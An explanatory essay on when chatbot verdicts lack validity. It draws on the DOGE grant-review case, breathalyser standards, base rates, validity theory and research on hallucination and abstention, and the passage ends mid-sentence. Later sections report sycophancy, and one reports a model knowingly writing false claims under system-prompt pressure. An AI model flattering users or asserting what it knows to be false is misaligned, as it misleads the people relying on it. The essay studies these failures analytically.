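# When users ask AI systems for judgments those systems cannot validly make

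## Background: asking a chatbot for a verdict

An AI-backed judgment is a conclusion about a particular case that a person or institution adopts because an AI system gave it. For example, a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot, asks whether a machine wrote it, reads "Yes, most likely", and fails the student. Other people ask whether a photograph is genuine or a colleague's excuse is a lie, and officials ask whether an application falls under a rule. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually answer such questions fluently and confidently, and the answer may well be right. Whether anyone should rely on it depends on its validity, which is how well evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the output.

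Such a judgment differs from information, advice and opinion, though a single conversation can contain all of them. A user who asks what "gaslighting" means wants information that a dictionary could supply. A user who asks whether to move out wants advice, and one who asks what the chatbot thinks of a partner's taste in films wants an inconsequential opinion. "Is my partner gaslighting me?" asks for a verdict on what a particular person did, which is true or false regardless of what the user would like to hear. It becomes an AI-backed judgment once the user adopts it and acts on it, for example by leaving.

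Studies of chatbot use do not count requests for verdicts separately. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of usage research, puts 49% of messages under "asking", which covers both advice and information. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a narrower count. Of about 639,000 conversations from different users, roughly 6% asked what the user specifically should do in their own life. Some of this guidance involves verdicts. Anthropic warns against a model agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" someone when it has heard only one side, and describes a user who wanted an estimate of their intelligence from a piece of their writing. One Claude model flattered the user, while a newer one declined because it had too little information. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma,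 McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some in which the assistant labelled absent people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive". It did not count these labels separately. Its wider subject was AI use that distorts people's beliefs, values or actions, and it put severe cases of this at fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Institutions ask chatbots for verdicts in bulk. In early 2025 Justin Fox was looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US agency that funds humanities research. Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that President Trump had just created. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes the method. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of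 each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The reply had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and stay under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions that went through this prompt. Fox never defined DEI for the chatbot and admitted to being unsure how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry tried to get American city governments to change their building codes, with a one-line reason about influence on municipal officials and the tag "#DEI". It also answered "Yes" for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, saying that the project offered insight into Jewish thought.

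Fox merged these answers with earlier ratings by the agency's staff. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received lists with a short "DEI Rationale" beside each grant, and did not know that ChatGPT had produced any of the rationales. When he was later shown some of them under oath, he agreed that they did not make sense and said that one "mischaracterizes the grant". About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel. ChatGPT's answers were not the only factor, since the staff ratings also counted, and another senior official testified that DOGE was after any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on May 7, 2026 (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). The ruling rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. It does not settle whether a chatbot could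 sort grants accurately if somebody first defined the category and then checked the results.

### How a chatbot comes to answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins with the words "Mary had a little". Most people would continue with "lamb", and so does the model. Predicting the next word can also answer questions. If a sentence stops just before the name of the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*, the most likely continuation is her name.

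At each step the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In a USC (2026) exercise, students type "The most important thing about education is" and inspect the ten most likely next words, none of which is the single right answer. The software picks one of the candidates, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different replies.

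A model that only continues text will not reliably behave like an assistant, so developers arrange the text to make an assistant's reply the natural continuation. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to a film script in which a person asks an AI a question and the AI's lines have been torn off. The model fills in the missing lines word by word. Further training then shapes those lines. In the common method that Sharma and colleagues outline, people give feedback on replies, a second model learns from that feedback which replies people prefer, and the second model's scores steer the training of the first. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as something like a character in a story, "the Assistant", whose part the language model writes. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning before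 they reply, search the web, or run a small program and use its result.

An answer produced this way can still be right. The system gets the actress's name right because the training text contained it many times, and models have also picked up skills from prediction and later training that nobody programmed into them. But it is hard to know when to rely on a verdict, because well-founded and groundless answers come out of the same process and look alike. Fox asked for a "Yes." or a "No." and a reason, so ChatGPT gave a verdict and a reason for the plastics history, as it did for everything else. The reason adds less than it seems to, because it is also predicted text and, in Fox's format, came after the verdict. Unless ChatGPT had first worked through the matter out of sight, it produced "Yes." and then a sentence that fitted it.

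Asking the chatbot whether it can be trusted does not solve this problem. An expert witness in Saratoga County, New York, had used a chatbot to cross-check calculations of lost value, and the judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Microsoft's Copilot whether it could be trusted. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, Copilot replied that calculations for legal matters have to meet strict standards. That is a sensible reply, but a model could give it whether or not the calculations were sound. Finding out how often a method goes wrong requires testing it on cases with known answers.

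### An instrument built for one question

The testing of police breathalysers is an example of such a trial. A breathalyser measures how much alcohol a sample of breath contains, and in the United States the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has set out how a device must perform before the agency will list it as suitable for collecting evidence. The tests in NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993) use air samples whose alcohol content the laboratory has set. The device measures each sample ten times, at four concentrations from 0.020 to 0.160 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. (The drink-driving limit in most states is 0.080.) The average of the ten readings must lie within 0.005 of the true value, or within 0.008 at the highest concentration, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they scatter,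 must stay below 0.0042. The limit on the average catches a device that is consistently wrong, while the limit on the standard deviation catches one that is right on average but whose individual readings vary too much to be useful.

Further tests check for conditions that might cause wrong readings. The laboratory adds acetone, which some people with diabetes have on their breath, and repeats the measurements. A tester who has drunk no alcohol for 48 hours blows into the device to check that it reads close to zero. The laboratory also tests the device at different room temperatures and supply voltages, and after time on a shaking table. One alternative test compares breath readings with blood samples from eight volunteers who have drunk different amounts of alcohol; the results for at least seven of the eight must fall within a set range. The manufacturer may check the device beforehand but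 cannot touch it during the tests. Any design change to a listed device must be submitted to NHTSA, which decides whether to test it again. If reports from the field suggest that a model is performing badly, the agency can have units bought on the open market and tested, and can remove the model from the list. The agency was still updating the list 24 years later (NHTSA, 2017).

Even so, the device only measures the amount of alcohol. The legislature decides, publicly and in advance, how much is too much for a driver. Fox's prompt left both steps to ChatGPT, which had to work out what a project was about and where DEI begins. Because nobody had defined where DEI begins, there was no answer key for scoring ChatGPT's judgments about the projects.

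Repeatability was a weakness of chatbots as well, at least in older versions. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) covers a study in which researchers asked 2024 and 2025 versions of ChatGPT whether scientific claims were true or false, and got alternating answers to the same question. A breath tester this inconsistent would fail NHTSA's test. A language model could be given the same kind of test. Testers would fix the question, the wording of the prompt and the version of the model, collect cases with known answers, including those most likely to mislead, and count the mistakes. But users have no guarantee that anyone has done this for the question they type.

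Many human experts have been in the same position. The closest precedent for AI-backed judgments is forensic science, which uses scientific and technical methods to answer legal questions, such as whose finger left a print, whether a particular gun fired a bullet, or who wrote a ransom note. Forensic examiners give verdicts on particular cases, often confidently, to judges and jurors who cannot check the work, and those verdicts can send a defendant to prison. Courts accepted several forensic techniques for decades before anyone measured how often the examiners were wrong, and by then some of those techniques had helped convict innocent people.

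### Counting the mistakes

Measuring a method's errors requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for each test case, known independently of that method. For a breathalyser, it is the amount of alcohol the laboratory put into the sample. For a detector of AI-written essays, testers might mix essays that students wrote by hand under supervision with essays that a chatbot generated. Two rates then describe the detector's performance. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it catches, here the AI-written essays it flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, here the human-written essays.

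A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that the flag is wrong. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being tested for is among the cases examined. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a school runs 1,000 essays through it. The table shows the expected results if 100 of the essays are AI-written and if only 10 are. Some figures include half an essay because they are averages over many such batches.

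| | 100 of 1,000 essays AI-written | 10 of 1,000 essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 90 | 9 |
| AI-written essays missed | 10 | 1 |
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Human essays correctly passed | 855 | 940.5 |
| All flagged essays | 135 | 58.5 |
| Share of flagged essays that are human | 33% | 85% |

In the first batch, the detector flags 135 essays, and 45 of those, or one in three, are by innocent students. False flags are this common because the 5% false positive rate applies to 900 essays, while the 90% sensitivity applies to only 100. In the second batch, the detector has the same error rates, but about 85% of its flags are wrong. If S is the sensitivity, F the false positive rate and B the base rate, the share of flags that are wrong is F(1 − B) / [SB + F(1 − B)], which rises toward 1 as B falls toward 0.

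The maker could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies about 95% of essays correctly in either batch. In the second batch, a detector that never flagged anything would be correct 99% of the time. For only one in ten flags in that batch to be wrong, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, or one in a thousand human-written essays.

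Base rates also depend on how people choose what to check. A teacher who tests only the three essays that already looked odd probably has a higher base rate than a school that screens everyone, so the same flag is more likely to be correct. By McMahon's account, Fox instead aimed the ChatGPT review at grants that the agency's staff had already marked "N/A" because they found no link to DEI or the related categories. If the staff were mostly right, true cases were rare among those grants, and even a fairly accurate method would have produced a list made up mostly of mistakes.

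## What it means for a judgment to be valid

To count a method's mistakes, people must first agree on what its answers mean. When a detector flags an essay, a teacher might take the flag to mean that the text resembles chatbot prose, that a chatbot wrote it, or that the student cheated. Tests of the detector can strongly support one of these readings and barely support another. Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because they had to explain what a score on an intelligence or personality test showed about the person who took it. Their work on the problem is called validity theory.

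### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

Nobody can check an anxiety test by putting a known amount of anxiety into a person, the way a laboratory can put a known amount of alcohol into an air sample. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how a tester could justify a claim to measure something like anxiety. They called it a construct, meaning an attribute that the tester assumes people have and expects to affect their results. In their imaginary example, test scores correlate at 0.50 (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but a tester who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and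 ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Further studies would support the anxiety explanation over the ambition one if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of a person's tenseness and with muddled thinking after electric shocks, but hardly at all with career aims or social class.

"One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." This is now the official view of the testing profession in the United States. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". There can be good evidence for using a mathematics test to place students in courses and none for using it to grade their teachers. It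 therefore makes little sense to call a test, a chatbot or an AI detector valid without naming an interpretation and a use.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave validity its broadest definition in 1989. Restating that definition, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on an assessment. Messick applied this to every way of observing and judging, including clinical appraisals and computer-generated written reports, so it covers a chatbot's verdict. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none", and new findings can raise or lower it.

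Messick named two main threats to validity. An assessment can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can measure things unrelated to the construct, as when poor readers who know the science lose marks on a science test because its prose is difficult. A chatbot asked whether a user's partner is gaslighting them faces both threats, because it has only one side of the story and its answer may depend on how well the user writes.

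Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the theory into something closer to a procedure. Whoever proposes to use a score writes out the chain of inferences that leads from a person's performance to the decision. Then others can check whether the chain is complete and coherent and whether each link is plausible. For the teacher who fails a student over a detector's flag, the chain might run as follows:

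1. The flag reflects how the essay reads, rather than something incidental such as its length or file format.
2. Among essays like this one, most of those that get flagged really are AI-written.
3. If a chatbot wrote the text, the student broke a rule of the course.
4. Breaking that rule justifies a failing grade.

The sensitivity, false positive rate and base rate help assess the second link but not the third, which fails if the course allowed students to have a chatbot translate their drafts. Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for a missing link.

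Some specialists think a single word should not cover the whole chain. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a certain use of it is justified. The argument has some merit, since a breath reading can be correct under a drink-driving law that is unfair, and no laboratory test will reveal the unfairness. But anyone acting on a verdict has to answer both questions, whether or not both are called validity.

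### Accuracy, repeatability, calibration and explanation

Developers often support claims about a model with its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. That accuracy measures only how well the model predicts what the answers represent. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how much the patient would benefit from it. A system could predict costs almost perfectly and still misjudge benefit, because a very ill person who cannot afford a doctor has low costs. The system would still score very well on a benchmark that used costs as its answers.

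Repeatability is easier to achieve than validity and does not guarantee it. A program that grades essays by counting the words will give the same essay the same mark every time. Developers can make a chatbot more consistent by removing the random choice among candidate words, but this does not make its judgments better founded. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of skill at interpreting data on which scores partly reflected a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Such a tendency can be very stable. Repeatability still matters, because a method whose results contradict each other from one day to the next is of little use.

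Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. But a system can be calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. A program that ignores the text and reports a 10% chance of AI authorship for every essay is perfectly calibrated on this batch. If a school then runs it on a batch in which only 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the program is no longer calibrated, because it still reports 10% when the actual rate is 1%.

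A persuasive explanation is probably the most tempting substitute for validation, since chatbots produce one whenever a user asks. ChatGPT gave a reason for linking the history of the plastics industry to DEI, but far better evidence supports the readings of a breathalyser, which gives no reasons. Cronbach and Meehl complained that test makers had offered "a finespun network of rationalizations" in place of validation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) concerns an AI model that assesses other models on nine cognitive dimensions. It produces six component judgments, excerpts of evidence, a reasoning trace and a confidence score for each dimension. The paper still treats all of this as the output of a measuring instrument that itself needs validating. An explanation helps when it points to something the reader can check, such as a sentence quoted from the grant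 description.

### Four ways for a verdict to lack validity

Sometimes there is no settled fact for a judgment to match. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Justin Fox's question about DEI had the same problem, and a more capable model would not have solved it. Some answers to such a question can still be wrong, such as "Yes" for a project that falls outside every definition anyone seriously proposes. The problem arises in the many cases where reasonable definitions disagree.

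In other cases the fact exists but the input does not contain it. A photograph of a masked man shows his eyes and forehead but not his mouth and chin. An image generator can replace the mask with a plausible mouth and chin, but it could just as well have drawn different ones. Let P(*y* | *x*) be the probability of fact *y* given input *x*. No method can do better than to name the most probable answer, so its chance of being right on input *x* is at most the largest value of P(*y* | *x*). If *x* carries no information about *y*, then P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*), and the best strategy is to name the most common answer whatever the input.

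Only more information can raise that limit. The input includes whatever the system remembers or can look up, since a model might recognise a celebrity by the eyes and supply the rest from memory. Partial information can still support a partial judgment. The visible skin might justify "probably over sixty" but not a portrait of the missing half of the face.

A third possibility is that the input contains the answer but the system cannot extract it. A recording of a conversation in Basque contains what the speakers said, but a listener who knows no Basque cannot report it. A listener who knows Basque could, and in the same way a finding that AI systems cannot make a certain judgment holds only for the systems tested. This failure can look just like missing information, because in both cases the system does no better than chance. If another method succeeds on the same inputs, they must contain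 the information. If every method fails, the question stays open unless there is an independent reason to think that the information never reached the input, as there is with the mask.

Finally, a system may do well on its tests without having been tested for the use in question. Suppose a company takes a detector that performed well on undergraduate essays and runs job applicants' cover letters through it. Cover letters are short and formulaic, and applicants may have copied phrases from the same templates. The detector might still work well, but the company has no reason to think so, and it should be the one to find out because it is proposing the new use. It can sometimes rely on the old results, but it needs either an argument that the differences do not matter or a check on a sample of cover letters whose origin is known.

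A chatbot's reading of coffee grounds can have a good claim to validity as an account of what a coffee reader would say, but none as a prediction. In this kind of fortune-telling, the drinker turns the cup over and a reader interprets the patterns the grounds leave. Given a photograph of the cup, a chatbot might report a bird near the rim, which means good news, and a wedding within the year. A survey could establish whether the patch looks like a bird to most people, and the photograph contains what is needed to answer. Whether a bird means good news in the tradition can be looked up. The chatbot could be quite reliable on both points. The wedding will either happen or not, but there is no reason to think that the grounds carry any information about it. "Good news" is an even weaker forecast, because almost any year contains some.

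Coffee grounds might conceivably show whether the drinker has a tremor, because the pattern depends partly on how the drinker handled the cup. Someone could test this by photographing the cups of people with and without a tremor and checking whether a reader can sort them. Until then, there is no more evidence for this idea than for predicting a wedding from the grounds.

A verdict can be true without being valid, because validity concerns the support for the verdict. Suppose a chatbot that cannot recognise AI-written text says that a machine wrote a certain essay, and the student then confesses. The verdict was true, but the teacher had no good grounds for relying on it. The confession supports the conclusion about this essay but adds little support for the method, since a coin toss would also be right half the time if half the essays were AI-written. Ten correct calls in a row would be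 better evidence for the method, provided that nobody picked them out of a longer list, because a coin would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar mistake among enthusiasts for the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The enthusiasts wanted to accept the whole system because some of its predictions had come true, and they overlooked the predictions that had failed.

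### How AI researchers took up the theory

These ideas reached AI research partly through the debate about fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) points out that computer systems often try to measure constructs that nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The systems have to infer these from observable data, using assumptions that may be wrong. Arrest records, for instance, are an imperfect measure of crime because some offenders are never arrested and some innocent people are. The paper also treats fairness itself as a construct with contested meanings, so disputes over its technical definition are often disputes about what fairness means.

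Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) put it more bluntly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*: "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They argued that journalists and policymakers tend to discuss whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. Their taxonomy separates conceptually or practically impossible tasks from failures of engineering and deployment. It overlaps a good deal with the four failures above. For example, a category without a definition is a conceptual problem, and use on an untested population is a deployment problem.

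Large language models have made the problem more pressing, because people use them for almost anything. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. For the humanities grants, these would be the loose set of meanings people attach to DEI, an explicit definition, the prompt, and the individual "Yes" or "No" answers. Fox skipped the explicit definition. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers appear to do much the same. Their training may partly explain this. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) contrasts social scientists, who worry about whether a test captures the concept, with computer scientists, who worry mainly about robustness and reproducibility.

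*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might claim that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Accuracy on textbook problems can be measured directly, so the first claim needs evidence that success on Olympiad problems predicts success on textbook ones. Expert reasoning is a construct, which can't be measured directly. To support the second claim, researchers would have to show that the Olympiad problems cover the important parts of expert reasoning, that the scores agree with other measures of it, and that the scores don't merely reflect something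 else, such as memory.

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a flawed test can still be useful. Olympiad results that do not prove expert reasoning can still support the more modest claim about textbook problems. Validity also matters in law because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have more obligations. The classification means little if the benchmarks do not track that risk.

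For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was intended to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

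These percentages depend on reviewers' judgments, and two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, though the pattern is too strong to be an artefact of these limitations.

Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were less sure that the scores measure logical reasoning. Other researchers had found that models scored markedly lower on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in the training data. A model can score well because it has the skill or because it has seen the answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell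 which.

Work from 2026 has tried to make such doubts measurable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents a statistical model that separates a language model's capabilities from the effects of its size and from measurement error. On a public leaderboard, it outperformed methods that account for only size or only measurement error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) deals with multi-stage automated evaluations, in which an error at one stage feeds into the next. For example, if each of three stages preserves the intended meaning 90% of the time, and the stages fail independently, all three succeed only 73% of the time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, still describes evaluation results as provisional and dependent on context. Even a good benchmark supports a claim about a model's general performance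 on a type of task, while the teacher needs to know about one essay.

### Is this too much to ask?

People rely on mechanics, friends and weather apps without demanding a validation study, so it may seem odd to hold a chatbot to a standard from professional testing. Testing specialists have made a similar complaint about their own theory. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, from Cambridge Assessment, says that doing everything the leading theorists call for "would require monumental effort". The official definition of validity is 21 words long, but a specialist wonders in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) whether the field can explain its meaning to outsiders.

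Kane's approach was partly an answer to this. A user does not need every kind of evidence for every test, only enough to support the links in that test's chain. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two films sounds more fun is claiming very little and needs hardly any evidence. Cronbach and Meehl also allow a test some use before the evidence is in. Until then, they write, it gives no justification for "terminal decisions", but it may serve as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means. A teacher could then treat a detector's flag as a reason to talk to the student about the essay, though not as a reason to fail it. This works only if somebody does look for other evidence. The acting chairman of the humanities agency could hardly treat ChatGPT's rationales as a chatbot's suggestions when he did not know a chatbot had written them.

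The comparison with mechanics is also weaker than it seems. A customer whose car will not start after a repair learns something about the mechanic. A teacher who fails an innocent student because a detector flagged the student's work may never discover the mistake, and may trust the detector more with each flag. When ordinary experience does not expose mistakes, someone has to look for them.

Validating a judgment need not take enormous effort. Bean and colleagues used an AI model to narrow down 2,189 articles for their review. They first compared its decisions with human labels on a sample of 50 articles, where it got an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines the share of relevant articles found with the share of selections that were correct. The model then narrowed the full set to 522 articles, and human reviewers decided which of those to include. Fifty articles is a small sample, and the model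 may have excluded some articles that belonged in the review, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. A score like that would be a poor basis for failing students, but in a survey of several hundred benchmarks, a few missing articles would probably change the percentages very little.

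## Why models answer when they have no basis for an answer

Chatbots often give an answer even when they have too little information. Replying "I can't tell" in those cases would spare users much of this checking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a DeepSeek model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

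Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. A groundless verdict on an essay or a partner arises in much the same way, although it may happen to be true. Both arise partly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never can learn what a date looks like but not which date is right. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made a similar argument earlier about models that predict text well.

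Despite these results, a finished chatbot can avoid making things up by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses this, and adds that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. Developers could teach a model when to decline in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this.

### Most tests reward a guess

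A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions and both know 60 of the answers. One model says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but its rubric may give "I don't know" a lower score than a decent answer with invented details.

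Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6 points. The model that guessed on 40 questions now gets 60 + 10 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the cautious one still has 60. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

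Yes-or-no verdicts need a larger penalty for mistakes than trivia questions do. The likelier of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so if a mistake loses 1 point (*t* = 0.5), giving that answer never scores worse on average than saying "I can't tell". A teacher who wants to be 95% sure before failing a student would need a penalty of 19 points.

The mathematics shows what would maximise a test score, but not that benchmark scoring made any particular chatbot overconfident, since developers also train their models on much else. A better scoring rule also helps only if models follow it. Kalai and colleagues suggest writing the threshold into each question, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this with short factual questions on 12 versions of four small open models. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a program that never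 answers.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention at that threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But with this line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Even when Moon stated the probability that a candidate answer was right, the threshold made very little difference to whether the models gave it. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. By Moon's account, four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in later work abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a program that always abstains.

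### Approval, wording and suspicion

Training on human feedback can also favour confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. The raters' preference is understandable, because a confident answer is more useful when it is right, and a rater who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell when it is wrong. Training for helpfulness may have a similar effect. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that do not exist, cites earlier work in which models trained to be helpful refused less often, even when a question had no answer.

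The wording of a question can also lead a model to answer. Justin Fox's prompt about the humanities grants required "Yes." or "No.", so replying "the description is too short to tell" would have broken the instructions. The question "Which chatbot wrote this essay?" assumes that a chatbot wrote it. Small changes in wording can have large effects even when the prompt allows abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt that told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold.

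Asking for a best guess is fine as long as everyone who uses the answer knows it is a guess. A doctor might ask for the most likely of five diagnoses to decide which test to run first. Problems start when someone passes on the guess without the request that prompted it, as happened with ChatGPT's rationales at the humanities agency.

A user's suspicion can also influence the verdict. A question like "I'm fairly sure my student used ChatGPT for this. Am I right?" invites agreement, and training on approval may make agreement more likely, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. A chatbot could reasonably give the suspicion some weight, since the essays that teachers suspect are probably AI-written more often than the rest, but the teacher already has that information. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 50%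 chance that a machine wrote the essay. If the chatbot agrees because of the suspicion in the question, and the teacher takes this as independent support and becomes 80% sure, the teacher has counted the same suspicion twice without learning anything new about the essay.

Users can check whether their wording influenced the verdict by asking again in a fresh conversation with the opposite suspicion: "I'm fairly sure she wrote this herself. Am I right?" If the verdict flips, the wording probably decided it. A verdict that stays the same may still have no basis for some other reason.

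Developers test for sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports on about 4,100 automated investigations of each model tested. The new model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. But it did worse on another test, which measures how often a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or from the system prompt (instructions that a developer gives the model in advance). Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to write false claims when a system prompt pushed for them, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified that claim as false and called the request "low-harm". A model can therefore give a false verdict even when it has the right answer available. These tests cover many kinds of agreement and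 pressure, so they do not measure how often a teacher's suspicion changes a model's verdict on an essay.

The explanation that comes with a verdict is little help in telling whether the model had a basis for it. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT named a thesis on boosting and online algorithms, completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot named a different thesis, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama named a third, at MIT in 2007. Each answer had the kind of detail that people associate with looking something up, but none had the right title or year.

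Confident advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, the study consisted of five experiments with 3,132 participants and used hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The results suggest that people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance will adopt a wrong answer when a machine offers one confidently. They do not show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general, because the advice in the study was regularly wrong.

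### Measuring overconfidence

A chatbot that cannot be certain could at least say how likely it is to be right. Researchers have two common ways to score such statements. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is

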